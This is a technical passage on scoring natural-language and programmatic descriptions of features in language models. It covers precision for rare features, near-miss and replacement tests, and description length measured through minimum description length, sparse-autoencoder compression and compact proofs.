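Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on firing tokens and the accuracy on silent tokens, so it doesn't depend on how often the feature fires. This makes it a poor measure for rare features. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, a description that predicts every real firing and an equal number of false ones has a precision of only 0.5. But its false-positive rate is about 0.001, so its balanced accuracy is about 0.9995.

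Oikarinen and colleagues found the same thing in their simulations. When a neuron fired on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall distinguished a correct description from one that was too broad. As firing became rarer, the difference between the two descriptions' scores shrank towards zero for accuracy, balanced accuracy and AUC (the share of pairs of one firing and one silent input that a score puts in the right order).

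### Published tests that use too many firings

Tests that oversample the inputs on which a component fires can miss false positives in its description. Friedman and colleagues tested attention rules on equal numbers of firing and silent passages, and Zhang did the same with Othello positions. *Semantic Regexes* uses 50 activating and 50 random passages per feature and reports balanced accuracy for detection and fuzzing. van der Ben and colleagues report AUC for both. The simulation test introduced by Bills and colleagues mixes the most strongly activating passages with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this mix with 25 inputs from a neuron's top 0.2% and 25 random ones, then added false positives to correct descriptions. The correlation fell for only 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when they sampled all inputs evenly. Foote and colleagues took every passage in their token-graph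 test from a neuron's top 20. Mu and Andreas avoided the problem by counting every pixel in their pictures.

Precision falls less in tests that judge whole passages. If a feature fires on one token in a thousand, up to 3% of 32-token passages contain a firing. A description with the same recall and false-positive rate on passages would have a precision of about 0.59.

A balanced test still gives usable estimates of r and f, and dashboards list each feature's activation density, which can be used as p in the formula. But a small sample can't show that f is as low as it needs to be. If a description produces no false positives on 50 silent passages, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 6% (at 95% confidence). In the example above, a precision of 0.5 requires f to be below 0.0009, and confirming that takes about 3,300 random silent tokens with no false positives. If a program can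 run the description, it is easier to test it on all the held-out text, or to check a sample of the places where it predicts firing.

Random tokens where the feature is inactive are right for estimating f, but they rarely test the details of a description. Passages that activate a sibling feature test those details better, as in the example of "noon" and "7:30 p.m." The two kinds of text need separate scores, because precision computed on a mixture depends mostly on how much of each kind it contains.

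Even with good negatives, one sample isn't enough. Van der Ben and colleagues scored about 250 features per experiment, then repeated the scoring with new random draws of activating examples from the same text. For detection, the share of the variation in scores that reflected stable differences between features was 0.18 in one model and 0.07 in the other. For simulation, it was slightly below zero in both, so a feature's score on one draw didn't predict its score on the next. The ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as often as expected by chance. Average scores hardly changed between draws, so they didn't reveal this instability. When comparing two descriptions of the same feature, it is best to score both on the same passages and repeat this with several draws.

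### Scoring the size of an activation

On/off scoring treats an activation just above the threshold the same as the strongest one in the corpus. Paulo and colleagues argue that this loses little for dictionary features. Because these features are almost always inactive, predicting the average firing activation when a feature is expected to fire, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance.

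Whether it does depends on how much the activations vary when the feature fires. Let μ be the mean of the activations above zero and σ their standard deviation. If a description knows exactly when a rare feature fires and always predicts μ, then

R² ≈ μ² / (μ² + σ²).

For the invented "p.m." feature, with activations of 6, 8 and 10, μ² is 64 and σ² is 2.7, so R² is 0.96 and little is left to explain. If σ is as large as μ, R² is only 0.5, and half of the variance is in the sizes of the activations. This can happen when a feature responds weakly to a word alone and strongly to the same word in a full sentence.

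When activation sizes matter, it helps to report both correlation and R². If a description's predictions are rescaled and shifted by the best constants, their R² equals the square of the correlation. A correlation of 0.9 with an R² of 0.2 therefore means that the description has the right pattern but the wrong scale or offset, and correcting these would raise R² to 0.81. A second score, computed only on tokens where the component fires, shows whether the description predicts sizes at all. An on/off description predicts the same number for all of these tokens, so its R² there can't be above zero.

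Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct descriptions they knew, such as the output neurons of image classifiers. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation reached 0.88, and F1 and IoU reached 0.81. They suggest that thresholds discard useful information and that no single threshold suits every neuron. When half of the sample came from the strongest activations, correlation fell to 0.66 and was no longer the highest-scoring measure.

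### Near-miss tests

A near-miss test changes one condition in the text at a time and compares the component's activation with the description's prediction. An edit that breaks a condition in the description should stop the component from activating, while an edit to something the description doesn't mention should make no difference. The table shows this test applied to the ordinary regex for the "p.m." feature, which requires digits, a colon and two more digits before "p.m." The activations are invented.

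| Sentence | What changed | Regex predicts | Activation on the last time word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors open at 7:30 p.m. | nothing | fires | 10 |
| Doors open at 7:30 a.m. | "p.m." | silent | 0 |
| Doors open for the p.m. shift | the clock time | silent | 0 |
| Surgery begins at 7:30 p.m. | the topic | fires | 9 |
| Doors open at half past seven p.m. | how the time is written | silent | 7 |

The regex is right about the first four sentences and wrong about the last, so a time must be present for the feature to activate, but it need not be written in digits. The test would also catch errors in the labels "p.m.", which fails on the third sentence, and "concert times", which fails on the fourth, though both could do well against random passages.

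A program can produce such edits for a token graph, a tree or a regex by changing one token at a time until the prediction flips. For a prose description, someone has to decide what the conditions are. Recording the new activation is more useful than recording only whether it passed the threshold, because many conditions weaken a response without ending it. For example, in the experiment on absence rules, adding distractor words lowered the average activation but never to zero. An edit can also change more than intended. Replacing "7:30" with "the" removes a clock time but also makes the sentence ungrammatical, so several different edits per condition are safer than one.

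### Feature sensitivity

The opposite question is whether a feature fires on new text that has everything its activating examples have in common. Tian and colleagues (see "Describing families of related features") measure a feature's sensitivity as the share of ten new texts on which it fires. GPT-4.1-mini wrote these texts from 15 activating examples, without seeing a label. The examples were ten of the strongest in 2 million tokens of text and five others, chosen with more weight on strong activations. The researchers cut each example to the firing token and the ten tokens on either side.

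The study sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature dictionary and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples and still activated on at least 90% of them after shortening. Most of these features had high sensitivity. Average sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.87 for dictionaries of this size and between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with 65,000 features. Sensitivity also fell with size in seven other dictionary designs, including Matryoshka.

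A feature's sensitivity correlated only weakly with its label's score (0.24). Human judges rated 62 texts that GPT-4.1-mini had written and that had failed to activate their feature. They considered only one unrelated to the feature's examples, which suggests that unsuitable texts weren't the main cause of low sensitivity. The new texts shared sequences of five or more tokens with the examples slightly less often than the examples did with each other, so they weren't just copies.

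A feature's low sensitivity lowers the precision of its description. If the feature fires on only half of the texts that people can't tell apart from its real examples, a description that covers those texts will be wrong about half of them unless it lists exceptions, such as "words that start with S, but not 'short'". Measuring sensitivity first gives a rough idea of how much precision to expect on such texts. It doesn't measure false alarms on other kinds of text, because every test text resembles one that made the feature fire. The method also counts any activation as firing, however weak.

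### Replacing the component

A replacement test runs the model with the description's predictions in place of the real activations. For a dictionary feature with direction d, real activation a and predicted activation â, the test adds (â − a)·d to the model's vector on every token. The rest of the vector stays the same, including the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The usual measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability.

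A small rise in loss proves little unless we know what happens without the component. These invented figures are for two components.

| What replaces the real activations | Loss, component A | Loss, component B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (real activations) | 3.200 | 3.200 |
| The description's predictions | 3.201 | 3.220 |
| The component's average activation | 3.202 | 3.290 |
| Zero (component deleted) | 3.202 | 3.300 |
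| A description of another component | 3.202 | 3.310 |

The description of A raises the loss by only 0.001, a twentieth of the rise for B. But deleting A raises it by just 0.002, so the model hardly uses A on this text and almost any description would pass. The share of the loss that a description recovers is

(loss when deleted − loss with description) / (loss when deleted − loss with real activations).

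This is 50% for A and 80% for B, but the 50% is unreliable because a difference of 0.001 could easily be noise. The heads that attend to the first token pose the same problem, as does the counting feature that Menon and colleagues could switch off without effect. Two remedies are to test on text where deletion matters and to replace many components together.

Deleting the component shows whether the model needs it at all. Replacing its activation with the average shows whether the model needs that activation to vary, which matters for neurons and heads that are always somewhat active. A rare feature's average is nearly zero, so this test adds little to deletion. Using a wrong description, preferably one that predicts firing about as often as the real one, shows whether the predicted activations have to occur in the right places.

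Deletion can be too weak a baseline, however. Gao and colleagues replaced a whole vector inside GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. This avoided 98.2% of the increase in loss caused by setting the vector to zero. Yet the resulting loss was what one would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. Setting the vector to zero ruins the model, so even a poor replacement looks excellent by comparison. Gao and colleagues prefer to report the amount of training compute that would give the same loss.

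### A replacement test for prose labels

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) ran this test on labels. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder with 32,768 features, 32 of them active per token, to imitate one layer of neurons in Pythia 160M, a small language model. Llama 3 8B then read each feature's label and a passage, and predicted the feature's activation on the last token on a scale of 0 to 10. They replaced the real activations with these predictions on 10,000 passages.

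Replacing the layer with the transcoder, using its real activations, raised the loss to that of a Pythia version trained on a quarter of the data. When all the activations were instead predicted from the labels, the loss matched that of a version trained on 10% to 15% of the data, which was hardly better than setting the layer's output to zero. When Paulo and Belrose used predicted activations for only a random subset of the features, the result was worse than deleting those features.

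False alarms explain most of this. A false-positive rate of 1% would give about 330 false alarms on every token, ten times the number of active features. The measured rate was around 20%, or about 6,500 false alarms per token. The researchers therefore adjusted each feature's predictions to have the same distribution as its real activations, which set most of them to zero. The results above include this adjustment. Without it, the model performed as if it had barely been trained. But the adjustment also removed many correct predictions. It was based on 10,000 predictions per feature, and only about ten of those would stay above zero for the average feature, which fires on one token in 1,024.

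The labels were one sentence long and the model that applied them was small, so a newer model with more detailed descriptions might do better. Still, the detection scores from balanced tests were a poor indicator of this failure, although features with higher scores had fewer false alarms and misses. Paulo and Belrose suggest making labels more specific by showing the explainer pairs of similar features.

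Replacement tests a description of when a component fires, but testing a description of the component's effect on the output requires amplifying the component, as the faithfulness measure in *Semantic Regexes* does. Paulo and colleagues recommend comparing descriptions of effects only when the components are amplified equally strongly, measured by how much the next-token probabilities change. If the amplification is strong enough, the model will produce nearly the same output every time, which is easy to describe.

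### Running descriptions by machine or with a language model

A program can run token graphs, decision trees, ordinary regexes and Python functions. It gives the same answer every time, so a wrong prediction comes from the description or the facts it relies on, such as a part-of-speech tag. Testing these descriptions on millions of tokens also takes little compute, whereas testing the labels in the experiment above took 327 million separate predictions from Llama for 10,000 tokens.

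Prose and semantic regexes need a language model to apply them, and its mistakes count against the description. Boggust and colleagues saw their judge misread the notation. The judge's instructions can also contain mistakes. In the detection prompt that *Semantic Regexes* prints, one worked example is a feature for "guys" in the phrase "you guys". Three of its five passages contain the phrase, but the sample answer says that none match. The passages probably come from the fuzzing prompt, where that answer is correct because the marks also cover other words. In detection, the example teaches the judge to reject correct matches. The prompts for both description formats include a version of it.

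Researchers can measure a judge's errors separately by giving it descriptions that a program can also check. For example, they could have it apply `[:symbol p.m.:]` to a few thousand passages and compare its answers with the results of a text search. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of the passages without "p.m." as matches, a 2% false-positive rate for a new label may be due entirely to the judge.

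## Choosing the length of a description

A longer description usually fits a component better. Adding a rule to an OR can't lower its recall, and a deeper tree can include every test in a shallower one and add more. A evaluation that measures only accuracy therefore favours long descriptions. In the extreme case, a list of every firing in the test text would have perfect precision and recall but explain nothing. To decide whether another rule is worth adding, we need ways to measure length and weigh it against errors.

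### Ways to count length

Each description format has its own usual unit of length. The table uses these units to give the lengths of the "p.m." feature descriptions from earlier sections. The semantic regex is the version without the optional bracket.

| Format | Usual unit | Length for the "p.m." feature |
|---|---|---|
| Prose label, "'p.m.' just after a clock time" | characters or words | 30 characters |
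| Semantic regex | characters or components | 35 characters, 2 components |
| Ordinary regex | characters | 19 characters |
| Token graph | paths | 4 paths |
| Decision tree | depth or number of questions | depth 2, 2 questions |
| Logical formula | concepts | 2 concepts |
| Python function | lines of code | 10 lines |

These numbers can mislead even within one format. The graph's four paths cover only four clock times, so a complete graph would be much longer. The tree and the formula are short because they use a test for clock times that somebody had already written. Depth also understates the size of a tree. A tree of depth four can contain up to 15 questions, and a tree of depth ten, Zhang's limit for the Othello features, can contain up to 1,023.

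Bits provide a common unit for the length of different kinds of description. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so naming one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, and picking one of the 320 board facts for an Othello tree takes 8.3. A rule that names three tokens and uses another 13 bits to specify how they combine is about 60 bits long.

### Bits for the description and bits for its errors

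Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same text, but only the sender knows where a feature fires. The sender transmits a description of the feature, followed by corrections to the description. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best description is the one that minimizes the total length of the description and corrections. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) writes this total as |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the length of the hypothesis and |D:H| is the length of the data once the receiver knows the hypothesis.

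As an example, a feature fires 1,000 times in a million tokens. If a share p of some tokens fires, an efficient code needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token to say which ones. With no description, p is 0.001 and the cost is 1,000,000 × 0.0114, or about 11,400 bits.

Now add one 60-bit rule with a precision and recall of 0.9. It predicts firing on 1,000 tokens and is right about 900 of them. The sender has to correct two kinds of error:

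- 100 of the 1,000 predicted tokens are false alarms. Identifying them costs 1,000 × H(0.1), or 469 bits.
- 100 of the other 999,000 tokens are misses. Identifying them costs 999,000 × H(100/999,000), or 1,473 bits.

The corrections take about 1,940 bits, and the total with the rule is about 2,000. A hundred such rules take 6,000 bits. If they reach a precision and recall of 0.98, they leave 20 false positives and 20 false negatives, and correcting these takes 141 + 341, or about 480 bits.

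| Description | Bits for rules | Corrections per million tokens | Total for 1 million tokens | Total for 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11,400 | 11,400 | 114,000 |
| One rule | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 | 19,500 |
| A hundred rules | 6,000 | 480 | 6,480 | 10,800 |

The single rule wins at one million tokens and the long list at ten million. The list costs 5,940 bits more to send but saves about 1,460 bits on every million tokens, so it becomes cheaper after 5,940/1,460, or about 4.1 million tokens. The best length therefore depends on how much text the description has to cover. (The receiver also needs to know the error rates, but these cost only a few bits.)

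MDL also gives the two kinds of error different weights. In this example, correcting a miss takes about 15 bits and correcting a false alarm about 5, because the receiver has to find the misses among many more tokens. A second 60-bit rule would shorten the total message if it caught at least five of the missed firings without adding false alarms.

The example leaves out the sizes of the activations. Sending each size with 7 bits of precision would add 7,000 bits to every total, unless the description also predicted sizes.

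The number of bits needed to encode a hypothesis can be hard to determine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two practical methods for models with adjustable parameters. The variational method adds a penalty for how far the fitted parameters have moved from their starting assumptions. The prequential method predicts each outcome in turn from the earlier ones and sums −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. It doesn't require a separate count of the hypothesis's bits, so it could be useful for prose descriptions.

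### Sparse autoencoders as a compression method

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same accounting to whole dictionaries. Their sender transmits a token's feature activations, and the receiver uses the decoder to turn them back into the model's vector. If L₀ of the D features are active and each activation takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

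L₀ × (B + log₂ D),

since the sender has to name every active feature and give its size. They compare three codes for GPT-2 small, all with B = 7.

| What the sender transmits | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 65 active features out of 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| The model's 768 numbers | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One feature from a dictionary with an entry for every possible 128-token passage | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

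The paper gives 13,993 bits for the last code. That equals 7 × 1,999, so Ayonrinde and colleagues apparently multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The ordinary autoencoder still needs the fewest bits, although they point out that it reproduces only 93% of the variance, while the other two codes lose nothing.

The table also leaves out the decoder, which the sender transmits only once. At 8 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take up 154 million bits, and the autoencoder saves that many bits after about 39,000 tokens. The last code would need a decoder with more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries, so no amount of text could save enough bits to offset it.

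Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They set a limit on the reconstruction error, trained autoencoders of several sizes that met it, and rounded the activations as coarsely as the limit allowed, to about 5 bits each. They then computed how many bits each autoencoder's activations needed. In small dictionaries with many active features, the features looked like dots or fragments of digits. In very large dictionaries with few active features, many features looked like whole digits from the collection. An autoencoder between these extremes needed the fewest bits, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

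The result is appealing, but it comes from one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the features by eye. For GPT-2, they did only the calculation above.

Description length can also help decide when to split features. Suppose 10% of pictures contain something blue and 10% contain a square. A dictionary can have two features, "blue" and "square", or three, "blue only", "square only" and "blue square". The three-feature dictionary always has fewer active features per picture on average, so a penalty on active features favours it. MDL favours it only if the two properties often occur together. If they are independent, so that 1% of pictures have both, the two-feature dictionary takes 0.938 bits per picture and the three-feature one takes 0.954. If 8% of pictures have both, the two-feature dictionary still takes 0.938 bits, but the three-feature one needs only 0.685.

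A general feature and a specific one can also share a code. Suppose 10% of pictures show an animal and half of those animals are birds. Separate features for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.573 bits per picture. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when there is an animal, takes 0.569. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the hierarchical code is always at least slightly shorter. A penalty on active features again favours the separate features, the arrangement that absorption produces.

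A short code isn't necessarily readable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement that people can understand each feature without knowing which others are active. Otherwise people might have to study features in combination, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs, too many to study one by one. Their code length counts only the bits needed to describe activations and directions. They acknowledge that turning these into natural language is a further step, so the dictionary with the shortest code could still contain features that nobody can label.

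### Compact proofs

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation by how much computation it saves in a proof. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers averaged 99.92% accuracy.

Each of their proofs uses a program that reads a model's weights and returns a percentage, and a mathematical argument that this percentage cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. They estimate a proof's length from the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

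The longest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 17 million. The shorter ones use an explanation of how the model works. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. A medium-length proof, called cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, checks only sequences with at most three distinct numbers. Gross and colleagues show that the results on these sequences determine the results on the rest. The shortest proofs also group all numbers well below the maximum and assume the worst case within each group.

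| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷, about 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The first shortening is worthwhile because it takes about four million times fewer operations and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The second reduces the operations by a further factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee falls because a proof has to use the worst case for anything that isn't calculated.

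The last row shows that length isn't the only thing that matters, because a refinement doubles the guarantee at about the same length. The refinement applies to sums of two terms that depend on a shared number. Minimising each term separately can give that number a different value in each term, even though it always has the same value in both. Moving the number's average effect from one term to the other before minimising makes the bound tighter.

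Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave looser guarantees and left fewer of the model's free parameters unexplained. For proofs of the same type, the guarantee was tighter on models that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity together.

The main obstacle is small errors that follow no known pattern. When the researchers approximated three matrices separately, the worst combination of errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out in practice. This would be a serious problem in a large model with many layers.

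Neurons are harder to compress than attention, but Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, managed it for a small transformer that adds two numbers a and b and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had checked what its neurons do by running all 59² = 3,481 inputs. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron works like one rectangle in an approximation of the area under a curve. For each of a handful of frequencies k, the neurons together approximate

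∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, c is a possible answer and φ runs from −π to π. The result is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron has its own φ and its own rectangle width, so one formula and a few numbers per neuron describe all 512 neurons. Describing each neuron separately would take much longer and would probably miss the pattern.

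This formula let Yip and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the approximation's error without running every input, in time proportional to the size of the layer. But both studies concern toy tasks with a known right answer, and there is no comparable theorem to prove about a label for a feature in a chatbot.

### Experiments with longer and shorter labels

Few experiments vary only the length of a prose label. The clearest is in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), where a language model labeled 2,240 features from 28 sparse autoencoders three times, each time with a different word limit. A judge then used each label to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the feature. Random guessing would get the whole order right 17% of the time.

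| Words requested | Average words received | Correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 23.0 | 57.3% |
| 30 | 29.3 | 58.9% |
| 60 | 35.5 | 60.2% |

Adding twelve words to the labels raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. The explainer largely ignored the length limits, so the experiment compares medium-length labels with slightly longer ones and doesn't test labels of five words or a hundred. Labels were less accurate for the quarter of features that contribute most to the total activation than for the rest, and longer labels didn't close this gap. It was 4.5 points with the shortest labels and 4.8 points with the longest.

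Features that are hard to describe tend to get longer labels and worse scores, so comparing existing labels would suggest that longer labels lower scores. Among the features that contribute most, Zhang and Wang found that low-scoring labels averaged 23.9 words and high-scoring ones 22.3, but the extra words probably didn't cause the low scores.

van der Ben and colleagues tested a stricter limit of ten words with two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. Simulation and detection scores fell for the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus-8B but hardly changed for the much smaller Pythia-160M. They give no exact values in the text, and the caption of their chart says instead that detection barely changed. Fuzzing seemed least sensitive to detail in the labels. This fits the finding by Chen that a rule that ignores the label can do very well on stored fuzzing tests.

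The effect of length on a single feature would be hard to see. For one feature in Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues got exactly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, from three random draws of examples, but its simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. A difference of a few points can be seen only in averages over many features.

In *Semantic Regexes*, the longer prose labels also scored higher than the shorter ones, but the explainer was given more passages when writing them, so length may not be the reason for the higher scores.

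All of this suggests that extra words help a little, but some prompts still require very short descriptions. *ADAG* (2026), which describes groups of neurons, tells its explainer to describe each group's effects on the output in "as few words as possible". Shorter labels are easier to scan, but they may leave out a condition such as "just after a clock time".

### Knowledge the reader already has

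A label is short partly because its reader already knows a lot. "Capital cities" is two words, or about 31 bits at 15.6 bits per word, while a list of nearly 200 capitals takes at least 3,000 bits. Someone who knows the capitals can make the same predictions from either description, but someone who doesn't would need the list as well as the label. Similarly, the tree for the "p.m." feature relies on a program that recognises clock times, and the regex on software that interprets `\d`.

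Description lengths in different formats are comparable only if they include everything the reader needs to interpret the description. If hundreds of features share a test for clock times, the test's length needs to be counted only once, so it may add few bits per feature. But it is hard to decide how many bits to count for a language model that knows English, and for a 60-bit rule, that number would exceed the rest of the total.

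A language model used as the simulator may also share knowledge with the explainer that people don't have. Oikarinen and Weng warn that an explainer could write in an unreadable code, or misunderstand a concept, and still get a high score if the simulator interprets the code or concept the same way. Minimising length would make such a code more likely, because it can be shorter than plain English.

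The same question comes up when researchers describe a model's weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into simple pieces, so that only a few are needed for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an earlier version of this approach as a way to minimise "mechanistic description length". Bushnaq and colleagues still ask, in a heading, what kind of description should be as short as possible.

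### Memorised examples and labels that are too short

Counting bits is a good defence against memorisation. A lookup table with a separate six-token sequence for each of the 1,000 firings would take about 94,000 bits, eight times as many as sending the firings with no description. The counter added to the Python function in an earlier section also fails, because its code takes more bits than the 10 or so needed to send three activations as whole numbers from 1 to 10.

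A long list of rules can still look better than it is if researchers measure its accuracy on the text they used to write it. In the worked example, the hundred rules use fewer total bits after 4.1 million tokens only if their precision and recall stay at 0.98 on new text. If both drop to 0.92, the list saves about 340 bits per million tokens instead of 1,460, and it takes almost 18 million tokens to make up for its extra length. The hundred skip-gram rules that most attention features needed would take about 2,900 bits per feature, because each rule picks two of 24,576 input features, so their accuracy on ordinary text matters a lot.

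People also need some of the redundancy that a perfect code removes. The regex for days of the week that misled readers in *Semantic Regexes* was accurate but too brief. An example sentence would have made the description longer and given an ideal receiver little new information, but it would probably have helped these readers.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that brevity is one of the most common stand-ins for readability, but that only tests with people can measure readability itself. Such tests give some support for short descriptions. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that Ramaswamy and colleagues found people are most accurate with explanations of up to about eight concepts. That work was on image models, so the best number may differ for features that respond to text.
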